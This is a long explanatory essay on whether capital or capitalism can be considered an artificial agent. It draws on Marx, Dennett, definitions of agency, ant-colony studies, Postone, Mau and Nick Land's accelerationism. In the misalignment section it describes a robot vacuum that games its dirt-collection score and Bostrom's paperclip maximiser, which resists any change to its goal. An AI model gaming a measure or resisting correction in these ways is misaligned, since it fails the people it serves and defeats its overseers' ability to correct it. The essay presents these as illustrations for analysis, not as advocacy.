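# Capitalism as an artificial agent, and what the idea does to thinking about AI risk and economic power

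## What would it mean to call capitalism an artificial agent?

Capitalism is the economic order of private ownership, wage labour, markets and production for profit. Economists usually treat it as a setting in which people and firms act. Some writers hold that the order itself, or something inside it, is also an agent that takes in information, pursues its own growth and uses people as means to that end. Karl Marx described capital this way in the nineteenth century, and since the 1990s the British philosopher Nick Land has gone further and identified capitalism with artificial intelligence. *Capital as Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper by the ETH Zurich researchers Carissimo and Korecki, defines capital as "a historical agential system" that consists of quantified value and whatever pursues more of it.

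People call capitalism an agent mostly to explain outcomes that hardly anyone seems to want. Carissimo and Korecki observe that most people want to protect the environment and do not want wars, yet environmental damage and the arms industry persist. When nobody manages to stop such outcomes, people may suspect that something else wants them, and Carissimo and Korecki write of "something akin to a will of its own". They also concede that capital can grow through investments that improve nature, and that trade does better in peacetime.

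A plainer explanation is that many people pursuing their own ends can jointly produce a result that none of them chose. *Extinction-level capitalism*, an essay on technology and politics, compares this to the Grand Canyon, which a river, the land and gravity made with no coordination. Nobody wonders whether the river cares about the dirt it carries away. A large effect that nobody intended is therefore poor evidence that the economy contains an agent.

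The answer has some bearing on policy. For harms that AI worsens but does not cause, *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) recommends that companies pay the energy and environmental costs of AI development, and that governments tax profits adequately and enforce antitrust law. Separating these harms from the ones AI causes is harder if capitalism is itself something like an AI than if it is only the setting in which people build AI.

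### Capital, market, corporation, capitalism

Writers on the subject slide between four things, often within a page.

Capital is wealth used to produce more wealth. Schools of economics disagree about what it consists of. Classical economists counted both the goods that production uses up and the goods that outlast it, neoclassical textbooks count durable produced goods, and Marx defined capital as value in the process of increasing itself. Carissimo and Korecki find that most of these definitions share one element, the potential to produce more capital. People who call capital the agent are referring to this positive feedback loop, in which a change causes more change in the same direction.

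A market is an arrangement in which buyers and sellers exchange things at prices, a definition that does not include growth. Yet people often speak of "the markets" as a power, as when they say that markets discipline the state. *The Third Artificial Intelligence* explains that governments borrow at rates the bond market sets, and that politicians who displease investors face capital flight and pressure on the currency. These pressures all consist of decisions by individual lenders and fund managers, but the word "discipline" describes them as a single act.

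A corporation is much more definite than capitalism. A state creates it under law, and it can own property, sign contracts and appear in court. Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, argues that large corporations are literally intelligent agents, distinct from even their most powerful members. Unlike markets, corporations plan. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* treats firms and markets as levels of a nested process, in which market competition is the outer check on what firms do internally.

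Capitalism as a whole includes all of these, along with wage labour and the laws that uphold property. It is the broadest candidate and the hardest to put a boundary around. Evidence about one candidate does not carry over to another. For example, capitalism has no equivalent of a corporation's board, which can make decisions in the corporation's name.

### How literally to take it

The claim also comes in three strengths, and much disagreement about it is really disagreement about which one is in play.

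At its weakest, the claim that capitalism is an artificial agent is a figure of speech, like saying that the market is nervous. A longer sentence about traders would mean the same thing.

The middle strength is as-if agency, which means treating something as an agent because this predicts its behaviour, without holding that it has a mind. The standard account is *True Believers*, by the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), which distinguishes three strategies of prediction. The physical stance is to work out what a thing will do from its material and the laws of physics. The design stance is to assume that it will work as designed, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. The intentional stance is to treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predict that it will act on those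 beliefs to get what it wants. This strategy works on people almost all the time. It also works on chess computers and, to some extent, on lightning, which an electrician once told Dennett "always wants to find the best way to ground".

Dennett saw a danger that the intentional stance, which predicts a thing's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it, might work on everything. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there, and correctly predict that it will stay put. But we already knew it would, so the beliefs and desires add no predictive power. Dennett says that we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it then succeeds is an objective fact. By this standard, "capital wants to grow" is justified only if it yields a prediction that does not follow just as easily from what individual investors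 and managers want.

One of Dennett's examples could help someone who thinks capitalism is an agent. He imagines Martians who can predict the motion of every particle on Wall Street. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and foresee exactly how his fingers will move. But they miss that the market would have followed the same course if he had moved his fingers in countless other ways, or if a different broker had placed the order. The pattern is real and does not depend on the particular people. A defender of capital's agency can make the same point about managers and investors, since much the same things would happen if they were replaced. I think this is a good argument for describing the economy at a level above individuals, but it doesn't establish agency. As Dennett notes, spark plugs are interchangeable too, and that is no reason to think an engine has desires.

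The strongest version of the idea is that capitalism is literally an agent. *How Marx's Capital Is About AI*, a blog essay, urges readers to take Marx at his word when he speaks of capital as a lifeform. On Dennett's view, the line between literal and as-if agency is less sharp than it looks, because any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in abundance is a believer in the fullest sense. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* applies this to AI safety, arguing that people should stop debating whether AI systems will "be agents" and ask how much sense it makes to consider a given system as one. But Dennett also thinks that rich and versatile behaviour severely constrains how a system must be organised internally. A literal claim about capital therefore needs some account of where in the economy the goal resides and how it steers what happens.

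### What counts as an agent, and as artificial

The most widely used definition of an agent in computer science is very broad. Russell and Norvig (2010), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their standard AI textbook, call an agent "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on it through actuators, the parts that produce effects. Mathematically, an agent's behaviour is a function from everything it has perceived so far to its next action. Roli, in *Intelligent agents*, a set of lecture slides based on the textbook, lists thermostats alongside humans and robots. Russell and Norvig intend the notion as a tool for analysis, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. They remark that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" on perceiving "2 + 2 =", but that this would hardly help anyone understand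 calculators.

Capital easily meets so loose a definition, but so does nearly everything else. It is more useful here to define an agent as something that takes in information and acts on its surroundings in pursuit of a goal. Some computer scientists require more. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) requires a measurable effect on the environment, a representation of the environment's state that persists over time, and goals pursued through multi-step planning, "not just optimization". *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) lists five necessary elements, including a standing intent and the revision of behaviour after feedback. By that paper's definition, a system that lacks any of the five may react or optimise, but it is not an agent. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes today's AI agents as persistent,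 autonomous and goal-directed systems that work in open environments, meaning ones for which they have no complete model.

"Artificial" is the easier word. It means made by people, but not necessarily designed by anyone, as with a language or a footpath across a field. Carissimo and Korecki count capital as artificial because it exists in quantities, such as sums of money, and because human work creates it. The economist Friedrich Hayek saw the market as a spontaneous order that emerges from the aims of the individuals who take part. All four candidates are artificial in this sense, although only the corporation has anything like a design.

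Two of the stricter definitions distinguish agents from things that merely optimise. An optimisation process is any process, with or without a mind, that steers outcomes towards high values of some measure. *Defining optimization*, an introduction to the subject by the research group Dovetail, acknowledges that there is no accepted formal definition. In a well-known proposal, *The ground of optimization*, Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a small set of end states, even when something disturbs it. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley qualifies. So does a tree, which can't be divided into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. Dovetail treats an agent as a special type of optimisation process, one that is "trying" to bring about the change. So capital could push the world steadily in one direction and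 still not be an agent.

### Four tests

To decide whether any of the candidates is an agent, one can put four questions to it:

1. Does it take in information?
2. Does it have one consistent goal that is not just the goals of its members?
3. Does it find new routes to that goal when something blocks the old one?
4. Does it act as a unit?

They are close to the conditions that Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, take from earlier philosophy: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to what it perceives in order to reach the goal. Abel and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on choices the observer makes beforehand. The goal condition is the most troublesome. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees can pass for a device whose goal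 is 20 degrees. A standard result in the branch of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour is that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, so observing a system's behaviour never settles what its goal is.

The question about blocked routes makes this less arbitrary, because one can obstruct a system and see what happens. If there is a barrier in Flint's valley, the ball stops behind it, but a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom lifts it over. Animals can fail this test too. Russell and Norvig describe the sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to her burrow and goes inside to inspect the burrow before bringing the caterpillar in. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the inspection, the wasp drags it back and inspects the burrow again, and she will repeat this dozens of times without changing her plan.

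A thermostat takes in information, but only a single reading. It has a consistent goal, the temperature its owner chose, and no members with competing goals. It corrects departures from that temperature, which makes it the usual example of negative feedback. But it has only one way to reach its goal, so if the boiler breaks down, it keeps signalling for heat. It acts as a unit, although Abel and colleagues point out that an observer could draw its boundary in several ways. Dennett adds that the same mechanism, attached to other equipment, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so little about it is specific to heat. He then imagines improving it until it can see people shivering, choose its own fuel and buy from the cheapest reliable dealer. He thinks it comes to have beliefs about the room somewhere along the way.

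An ant colony is a better comparison for an economy, because it has members. In *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants*, Chan, Weinberg and colleagues (2026) destroyed the nests of ten small colonies and offered each colony six different choices between two new homes. Scouts inspect the candidates and lead others to the ones they favour. Once enough ants are at a site to form a quorum, they start carrying the rest of the colony there. In two of the tests that set a dark nest against a bright one, the colonies almost always took the dark one, whatever else differed. A colony also does not simply choose as its average ant would. Single ants take longer to decide and, unlike colonies, can be swayed by an inferior third option.

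Colonies can also reroute, up to a point. *Current-reinforced random walks for constructing transport networks* describes an experiment in which Argentine ants found the shortest path through a maze and, after the experimenters blocked it, adapted to the new shortest path. But *Key Factors for the Emergence of Collective Decision in Invertebrates*, a review, reports that many species cannot switch to a richer food source once the colony has concentrated on a poorer one. The scent trail that coordinates the ants also makes it harder for them to abandon their earlier choice, and the more slowly it fades, the harder it is to switch. Colonies are usually united, but one of Chan's split between two nests and never reunited.

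A chess program does well on all four tests. It reads the position, plays to win, looks for another line when its opponent closes one off, and makes one move at a time as a single player. Dennett says such a program will not take a knight if it sees that it would lose a rook by doing so. But the program can represent only what happens on the board, so it cannot respond to someone pulling out the plug. A system can therefore pass the tests within a narrow domain and be completely helpless outside it.

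### Misalignment and the paperclip maximiser

Much of the appeal of comparing capitalism to AI comes from a worry about misalignment, a gap between what a system pursues and what the people affected by it want or need. Russell and Norvig illustrate misalignment with a robot vacuum cleaner whose designers score it by the amount of dirt it picks up. The robot can get the best score by cleaning the floor, dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. The designers wanted a clean floor but measured something else, so the robot can fail them without malfunctioning. Critics of capitalism similarly complain that profit is a poor measure of what people need.

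The stakes rise with the system's ability. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains "in practically every field", including social skills and scientific creativity. Such an intellect need not have humanlike motives. Bostrom's example, now known as the paperclip maximiser, is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It does not hate people, but its goal takes no account of them, and it turns first the earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. It also resists any attempt to change its goal, because it would make fewer paperclips with a different one.

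Bostrom considered whether social superintelligences already exist and concluded that they don't. Corporations and the scientific community can do things that no individual can, but they are "not sufficiently integrated" to count as intellects, and in many fields they perform much worse than one person. For instance, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. This is a demanding version of the fourth test. It rules out superintelligence but leaves open whether a corporation is a lesser kind of agent, as an ant colony might be even though it can't hold a conversation.

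## Why did Marx describe capital as a subject that moves itself?

In the fourth chapter of *Capital*, first published in 1867, Marx argued that capital's goal lies in a pattern of buying and selling that makes sense only if it ends with more money than it began with, and in the owners who adopt that increase as their own purpose.

### Buying in order to sell

Marx, in *Capital Volume One*, compares two ways of using money. A farmer sells corn for £3 and spends the £3 on clothes. Marx writes this as C–M–C, for commodity, money, commodity. The farmer is finished once he has the clothes he wanted. A merchant buys first and then sells, paying £100 for 2,000 pounds of cotton and reselling it for £110. He starts and ends with money, which would be pointless if the two sums were equal. Marx therefore writes the merchant's circuit as M–C–M′, where M′ is the original sum plus an increment he calls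 surplus-value. Money becomes capital when someone uses it this way.

The farmer can stop trading once he has the clothes he needs, but nothing in the merchant's circuit gives him a reason to stop. His £110 is still a limited sum and differs from £100 only in amount, so any reason he had to increase the £100 applies equally to the £110. If he reinvests everything at the same rate of profit, he has £121 after the second round, about £259 after the tenth and over £11,700 after the fiftieth. This is positive feedback, since each gain increases the sum he invests in the next round. If he locks the £110 in a chest instead, it earns nothing and stops being capital. Aristotle, whom Marx credits with an early version of this distinction, held that managing a household has a limit, because a household needs only so many useful things, whereas making money by trade has none.

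Marx argues that no sum of money counts as enough, so only something outside the process can end it. Capital need not grow forever, since the merchant can lose his cargo, run out of customers or retire. An owner could also stop because he feels rich enough, so Marx needs a further argument to explain why owners can't all stop.

Marx also had to explain where the extra £10 comes from. A merchant can get it by overcharging a customer, but the customer loses what the merchant gains, so owners as a group are no richer. He argued that it comes from hired labour. Suppose a mill owner spends £80 on cotton and machine wear and £20 on wages, and the spinners' work adds £30 of value. The yarn sells for £110, and the owner keeps £10 that the spinners produced but were not paid for. In Marx's theory, only labour adds new value, and machines just pass on what they cost. Most economists today reject that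 theory, but the circuit doesn't depend on it, because firms spend money to get more back whatever the source of profit.

### The automatic subject and the vampire

After setting out the formula, Marx turns from the merchant to the money. Value takes the form of money, then of goods, then of money again, and it grows in the process. Marx calls it an *automatisches Subjekt*. In one English translation, value "assumes an automatically active character", which loses the noun "subject". The Penguin edition uses "automatic subject", the phrase that the philosopher Rebecca Carson explains in Animate Assembly's *Capital*.

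Both words in "automatic subject" can mislead a modern reader. Micaloni (2024), in *Automatic subject*, argues that "automatic" here means able to move itself, rather than reacting mechanically to something outside. "Subject" comes from the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, who described history as the development of Spirit, a substance that moves itself and is the subject of its own process. A subject in this sense persists through a series of changes and also causes them. Value clearly persists, since a bookkeeper can follow £100 into cotton and out again as £110. It is much less clear that value, rather than the merchant, causes the changes.

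Marx gives reasons not to take this description literally. His tone is mocking when he says that value has acquired an "occult quality" of adding to itself, that it lays golden eggs, and that the original sum and its surplus are like a father and son who are one person. He ends the chapter by calling M–C–M′ the formula of capital "as it appears prima facie within the sphere of circulation", which is how capital looks to someone who sees the buying and selling but not the production.

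In his chapter on the working day, Marx calls capital "dead labour, that, vampire-like, only lives by sucking living labour". Dead labour is past work stored up in machines, buildings and materials, and living labour is the work people are doing now. A spinner in a mill uses machines that other workers built, but the machines belong to the owner, who runs them to get as much new work out of the spinner as possible. In manuscripts of 1863, Marx describes this as an inversion in which past labour becomes the "sovereign" of present labour (quoted in an editorial note to Bonefeld's *Capital as subject and the existence of labor*, 1995).

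Marx's two images of capital don't fit together perfectly, because an automatic subject moves itself while a vampire needs victims to survive. Nick Land later took up the idea of self-movement, but most Marxists have insisted that capital depends on workers' labor.

### Why the owner's wishes hardly matter

Money needs someone to spend it, and Marx describes the capitalist who does this as "capital personified and endowed with consciousness and a will". This describes an owner only in so far as the pursuit of ever more wealth is the sole motive of his operations. Outside that role, he may be a generous father or a lover of music. Marx also calls the capitalist a "rational miser" because he shares the miser's passion for riches but tries to satisfy it by putting money back into circulation instead of hoarding it.

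The only will in this picture is human, but competition makes owners serve the growth of capital even when they would prefer something else. Suppose three mills sell yarn at £1 a pound and spend 90p to make it. One owner puts her profits into better machines, cuts her costs to 70p and lowers her price to 85p. A second owner has been spending his profits on a country house. If he matches her price, he loses 5p on every pound of yarn. Had he saved his profits, he could bear the losses for longer, but he would eventually have to buy the machines, sell the mill or go bankrupt. If everyone buys the machines, the price falls towards the new cost, the first owner loses her advantage, and the owners start looking for the next improvement.

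The sociologist Simon Clarke concluded that the individual capitalist "is no less subject to the power of money than is the worker" (quoted in Bonefeld, 2024, *Notes on Wealth as a Real Abstraction and the Critique of Suffering*). But the two have very different things to lose. Bonefeld adds that a firm's collapse is particularly painful for its workers, who lose their means of subsistence along with their jobs.

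The argument is stronger where competition is stronger. An owner with a patent or a local monopoly can spend the profits on houses for years. Under fierce competition, Marx's account predicts that owners with very different characters will behave alike, and that replacing a greedy owner with a kind one will change little. This partly meets Dennett's standard for as-if agency, but a sceptic can derive the same prediction from the fact that each owner, like their rivals, wants to stay solvent.

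### An appearance with real effects

Marx used the term "commodity fetishism" for the way products seem to acquire powers of their own. A fetish is an object that worshippers believe has such powers. Marx's example, which Carson quotes, is a table. As furniture it is ordinary wood, but Marx writes that once it is for sale it stands on its head and produces "grotesque ideas" out of its wooden brain. He is joking about the table's value. Its price seems to be a property of the table, like its weight, yet the price can fall and ruin the carpenter while the table stays the same. The price depends on how many other people make tables, how quickly they work and what buyers will pay. The carpenter never meets most of these people, and he experiences his relations with them as the price of his table.

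Fetishism is more than a mistake, because explaining it doesn't make it go away. A carpenter who has read *Capital* still can't sell his table for more than the going price. Werner Bonefeld, a political theorist at the University of York, stresses that fetishism is real for this reason. Coins "are not subjects", he writes, yet they impose themselves on people, who depend on money for food and shelter.

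A bank run works the same way. Every depositor may know that the run consists entirely of depositors, yet each still has good reason to withdraw money today. Capital's independence is likewise an appearance, in that it would disappear if people stopped organising production through the exchange of commodities. But it is also a real effect, because no individual can make it disappear by ignoring prices.

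### Is capital the subject of modern history?

The social theorist Moishe Postone took the phrase "automatic subject" more seriously than almost anyone. The Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács had cast the working class as the Subject of history in Hegel's sense. Postone replies, in *Rethinking Marx's Critical Theory*, that Marx gave that role to capital. On this reading, capital consists of workers' labour, and overcoming capitalism would mean abolishing that kind of labour, not realising workers as the Subject. People would then become "the subjects of their own social practices" for the first time, Postone writes in his main book, *Time, Labor, and Social Domination* (1993), as quoted in Autonomies (2018).

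Postone's theory is about impersonal domination, in which economic relations constrain people without anyone in particular giving orders. He illustrates it with what he calls a treadmill. Suppose weavers make 10 yards of cloth an hour and a new loom raises this to 20. The first firm to install it gains, because it can sell twice as much at nearly the old price. Once every firm has the loom, an hour of weaving produces the same value as before, spread over 20 yards. Society has twice as much cloth, but no firm has an advantage any more, so each has to raise productivity again to get ahead.

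Postone traces the treadmill to Marx's measurement of value in labour time and treats competition only as the way the pattern spreads. Nesbitt, in *From the Moving Contradiction to the Automatic Subject*, emphasizes competition more, because it forces each firm to adopt the new method or close. Nesbitt's emphasis is easier to defend, since firms would face the same pressure even if Marx were wrong about labour time.

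Postone cites the welfare state as historical evidence. It expanded in all the Western industrial countries for about twenty-five years after the Second World War and then contracted from the early 1970s, whichever party was in power. He infers that something more general than political decisions caused this. The pattern suggests a shared constraint, but slower growth and higher oil prices could have constrained all these governments even if capital is not a Subject. Aufheben's *Moishe Postone's Time, labour and social domination* (2007), a review in a libertarian Marxist magazine, objects that Postone never tests his theory against the details of any actual economy.

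Some critics deny that the theory is Marx's. Cosmonaut's *Anti-Postone* (2022) accuses Postone of attributing to Marx the view that labour is the source of all wealth, which Marx explicitly rejected. This charge looks weak, because Postone says in *Rethinking Marx's Critical Theory* that material wealth also depends on knowledge and natural conditions, and that only value is constituted by labour alone. The critics have better evidence in an 1844 passage, quoted in Blunden's *The Subject. Philosophical Foundations* (2005), where Marx wrote that "history does nothing" because only living people fight and own things. If history is not a person, it is hard to see why capital should be one. Postone would answer that the later Marx gave up the idea of a force driving history in general and described a direction peculiar to capitalism.

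Bonefeld objects to calling capital a subject at all, whatever Marx meant. *Social Form, Critique and Human Dignity* (2005) argues that capital is a social relationship, the form that human labour takes when workers don't own the means of production, rather than a thing or a subject that created itself. People's own activity then confronts them as a foreign power, which Marxists call alienated labour. Calling capital the subject takes that power for granted instead of explaining it. Bonefeld adds that only people, not economic systems, go on strike or struggle to make ends meet.

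The two men agree on more than their language suggests. Postone too says that human practices make up capital, that its logic is blind, and that it is only "quasi-independent" of the people involved. Their real disagreement is about whether those people can fight it. Jackson, in *Lebowitz, Lukács and Postone*, brings up Marx's history of the English factory laws, in which a workers' movement and government inspectors together won legal limits on working hours. Jackson writes that, for Postone, such struggles help to constitute capitalism and do not challenge it. The reasoning, as Nesbitt explains it, is that conflict with workers drives owners to replace labour with machinery, which raises productivity. Bonefeld objects, in *Critical Theory and the Critique of Antisemitism*, that this takes the politics out of political economy. The factory laws partly support both sides, because workers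 did change the conditions under which owners could make a profit, but capital went on growing under the new ones.

### Mute compulsion

The Danish philosopher Søren Mau offers a way past this dispute by asking how the power works. Marx wrote that once capitalism exists, the "mute compulsion of economic relations" usually keeps workers in their place. Mau (2021), in *'The Mute Compulsion of Economic Relations'*, distinguishes this from violence, which threatens people's bodies, and ideology, which shapes how they understand the world. Economic power works on people's surroundings, so that they have to act in certain ways to live. A worker without land or tools of her own can leave any particular employer, but she still has to work for one, even if nobody threatens her. Mau accepts that the state's force still stands behind property and that capitalism needs all three kinds of power.

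Mau finds two relations here, one between the people who own the means of production and those who don't, and another between competing sellers. Postone concentrates on the market, which dominates owners and workers alike. Mau replies that markets can govern a whole society only where most people have to sell their labour, so the domination of everyone depends on the domination of one class by another. Mau's reply also answers Aufheben's complaint that Postone leaves out dispossession, while keeping the idea of impersonal power.

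Some of this power regulates itself. When capital accumulates quickly, employers compete for workers and wages rise. Higher wages cut into profits and slow investment, which reduces the demand for labour and brings wages down again. This negative feedback works without any employer intending it. Mau thinks this explains why capitalism always produces some unemployment, but he rejects Marx's further claim that the number of unemployed people must grow in the long run.

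### Marx's capital and the four tests

Marx's capital takes in information, at least through the owners he calls its personifications, who read prices, costs and rates of profit and move their money accordingly. The circuit M–C–M′ perceives nothing by itself, but an ant colony also perceives only through its ants. That the information is spread across many owners is therefore not a strong objection to treating capital as an agent.

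There is a strong case that a single capital, such as the money in one mill, has a consistent goal. Competition makes it pursue growth whether or not its owner is greedy, so the goal doesn't simply reflect the owner's wishes. The case is weaker for capital as a whole. The mill owner who cuts her price to 85p enlarges her own capital by destroying part of someone else's, and if all three mills cut their prices, all three may earn less. Marx called capitalists "hostile brothers" who divide the loot. Each pursues the growth of their own capital, but none pursues the growth of the total, and it is hard to find anything else in Marx's account that does.

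Capital does best on finding new routes when old ones are blocked. When the law stopped owners from lengthening the working day, they could still use faster machines to get more out of each hour. Mau describes how container ports and worldwide supply chains let firms move production when workers, governments or nature get in the way. Unlike the sphex wasp, capital does not keep repeating a step that has stopped working. But this flexibility comes from many owners trying different things and competition removing those who choose badly, and an observer who sees only the result could easily mistake it for the work of a single planner.

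Even the writers most impressed by capital's power stop short of saying that it acts as a unit. Postone denies that capital exists as a "unitary totality", and Mau says that there is no centre from which its power radiates. An economic crisis shows this most clearly. Nobody chooses which firms will fail, and every firm is trying to survive. But the survivors buy up the failed firms' machines cheaply and profits recover, so from a distance capital seems to have sacrificed a part of itself to save the rest. Capital has no equivalent of the move that brings most ant colonies into one nest, because the competition that drives each firm to grow also sets the firms against one another.

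## What does Nick Land mean by saying that capitalism is artificial intelligence?

Nick Land keeps Marx's idea that capital moves itself, but rejects Marx's view that it depends on workers' labour. He holds that the growth of capital and the development of machine intelligence are one process, and that mankind is "its temporary host, not its master".

Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick in the 1990s and belonged to its Cybernetic Culture Research Unit. The group mixed philosophy with science fiction, rave music and cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines and living things. Sadie Plant, who had led the group, left academia in 1997. Blaze Media reports that Land took over and resigned the next year under pressure from the university. Much of *Fanged Noumena* (2011) consists of essays he wrote at Warwick, which read as much like horror fiction as philosophy.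 In the 2010s he became a leading writer of neoreaction, a far-right authoritarian movement.

Land (2014), in *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence*, a short conference talk, said that the idea in the title had guided all his work for twenty years. Teleology explains a process by the end it tends towards, so the title means that capitalism and AI share an end. The talk mostly points to parallels. Engineers who let simple robot parts organise themselves use much the same vocabulary as economists who want markets left alone, and people who want to make AI safe resemble people who want to regulate the economy. The argument itself is in two other texts, *Teleoplexy*, an essay that Mackay and Avanessian published in *#ACCELERATE#* (2014), and Land's *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017). It has roughly five steps:

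1. Capitalism detaches people, goods and money from the places and customs that held them.
2. This detachment feeds itself, because commerce and industry stimulate each other.
3. Saving and technology are two sides of one process, so nobody can separate economic growth from technological growth.
4. Prices steer the process by gathering information and directing money, which is a kind of thinking.
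5. A process that keeps improving its own means of thinking is heading for an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. AI is heading there too, so capitalism and AI are the same process.

### Deterritorialisation

Land took the first step of his argument from *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), by the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. They used the word "deterritorialisation" for the loosening of old ties. For example, an English villager might graze a cow on the common, owe duties to a landlord and expect his son to live the same way. When the landlord fences off the common, the villager has to sell his labour, and he can sell it in Manchester as easily as at home. Deleuze and Guattari thought capitalism does this to nearly everything. They asked whether the revolutionary path might be to go further "in the movement of the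 market" rather than withdraw from it.

Land puts this in engineering terms. He equates a thermostat's negative feedback with territory, because it holds a room at one temperature, and positive feedback with deterritorialisation, because it moves a system further and further from its starting point. Accelerationism is the family of views that the dynamics of capitalism and technology should be intensified or cannot be stopped. Land says its only real subject has always been deterritorialisation.

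This translation is too quick, because a villager who leaves for Manchester has broken one set of ties, but that doesn't make the next break more likely, as positive feedback would require. The Lithuanian philosopher Linartas Tuomas (2022), in *Akseleracijos ekstazė* ("The Ecstasy of Acceleration"), adds that Deleuze and Guattari said their "machines" were not cybernetic machines in the ordinary sense. They also thought that while capitalism loosens old ties it creates new ones, which they called reterritorialisation. For example, the villager who moved to Manchester in time acquires a new landlord, a trade union and a football club.

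### A loop that feeds itself

The second step has more historical evidence to support it. A railway that carries cotton to port makes cloth cheaper, cheaper cloth finds more buyers, and the extra trade pays for more railways. Land says this loop "grows in order to grow". Industrial economies have grown this way for two centuries, with interruptions.

Positive feedback alone doesn't make something an agent. A fire spreads by heating the wood next to it, but it has no goal, and it goes out when it reaches a river. Land's favourite comparison is an explosion, which also feeds itself without pursuing a goal. In *Teleoplexy* he writes that explosions seldom last, and predicts that the main practical business of modern civilisation will be "the controlled explosion", which people call governance or regulation.

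Early cybernetics would have located purpose in the controls instead. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tied purpose to negative feedback. One of their examples was a torpedo that seeks its target. It detects how far off course it is and corrects its heading, and because of these corrections an observer can say that it has a goal. By this standard a thermostat has a purpose, but a runaway loop does not, because it corrects nothing. The purposes in an economy would then belong to the parts that make corrections, which Land regards as brakes, such as a central bank with an inflation target or a manager with a budget.

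In *Teleoplexy*, Land argues that we identify purpose with stability because established interests were the first to define it. People ask what kind of future they want, as if the present order were the goal and everything else a means to it. Capitalism reverses this by making the means of production the purpose of production. For example, chipmakers use computers to design better chips, which go into the computers that design the next ones. Land calls this inverted purpose "teleoplexy". It comes in degrees, like temperature, and he declares it "indistinguishable from intelligence".

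A fire that has burned for ten hours is no better at burning than it was in the first, whereas machine tools make more accurate machine tools. On Land's view, intelligence itself escalates. I think this is a real difference between industry and a fire, but something can become more capable without having a goal. Scientists have used their instruments to build better instruments for four centuries, and that doesn't make the scientific community a single mind. Defining intelligence so broadly also creates a problem for Land. Alex Williams, in an essay for e-flux, reports an objection from Land's former student Ray Brassier. If thought is just one more difference among the differences that make up the world, then everything thinks to some extent, and it is no great discovery that capitalism does too.

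### Saving and technology

The third step comes from the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who wrote in the late nineteenth century that people often produce more by taking a roundabout route. Suppose a fisherman catches 4 fish a day with his hands and eats 3. A net takes ten days to make, so he first has to save 30 fish to eat while he works. At 1 fish a day, that takes a month. With the net he catches 12 a day and can save 9. A boat takes thirty days to build, so he needs 90 fish, but he can now save them in ten days.

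The fisherman needed both savings and technology. He needed the dried fish to survive while he made the net, but the fish would only have been food if he hadn't had the idea of a net. Land concludes in *Teleoplexy* that technology and economics are barely distinct once growth is under way. He combines the two words into "techonomic" and defines acceleration as the time-structure of capital accumulation.

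The example supports a close link between saving and technology, but it doesn't involve capitalism, since the fisherman has no employees, competitors or market. A monastery can save to build a mill, and the Soviet government held down consumption in the 1930s to build steelworks. Böhm-Bawerk himself thought a socialist economy would face the same choice between present and future goods.

He also didn't predict acceleration. He held that as production becomes more roundabout, each further extension usually adds less. Ten days spent on the net added 8 fish a day, while thirty days spent on the boat might add only another 8. Accelerating growth therefore requires a steady supply of new inventions as well as savings. The fisherman could also stop once he had his boat, so Land needs something like Marx's account of competition to explain why the fisherman has to keep going.

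### Do prices think?

Economists such as Hayek had long held that prices carry knowledge that no single person has. Land is more interested in the prices of shares and other assets, because these include forecasts. Suppose investors come to believe that a company with no profits will be earning £1 billion a year in ten years' time. Its share price rises today, and it sells new shares to hire engineers and buy machines. Profits that may never exist have then moved real people and materials. Land writes that asset values based on such forecasts "acquire a power of command" over the economy.

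He then imagines prices directing money into automation, and automation improving the pricing. He thinks computerised financial markets are ultimately a way for capital to measure itself. The question behind them, "How much is the world worth?", is to him ultimately the same as the question of what the earth can do. In his view, capital would become self-aware if it found the prices that sent money into machines that copy and improve themselves as fast as possible.

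This is the best part of the theory. It gives capital a definite way to take in information, and explains how forecasts steer investment without a central planner. But Land doesn't explain why prices should favour intelligence over anything else people will pay for. The market will also build yachts if rich people want them. Bitcoin is an awkward case for Land, who, Tuomas finds, treats it as the best evidence that capital is becoming autonomous. The currency runs without a bank, and a computer program rewards the people who maintain it. But the computers that earn these rewards use enormous amounts of electricity on calculations that have no use outside the system. A rise in the price of bitcoin draws more computing power into those calculations without making any machine more intelligent.

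Land recognizes how hard his claim would be to test. Prices are relative to one another, they depend on guesses about the future, and any estimate of the system's value becomes part of the system. He says accelerationism must eventually measure teleoplexy "or disintegrate trying", but he doesn't offer a measure in the essay.

Williams also reports a more technical doubt from the Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani, that a process based on computation should not be able to run away as Land expects. Digital computers work in separate steps and round off their numbers, whereas tiny differences in a natural system can grow into large ones. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because computers forecast the weather usefully despite the rounding, and AI has advanced very quickly on digital hardware.

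### What kind of identity?

In a 2017 interview that Tuomas quotes, Land calls capitalism and AI the same phenomenon and the same process. This is a stronger claim than saying that capitalism resembles AI, produces it, or shares a cause with it.

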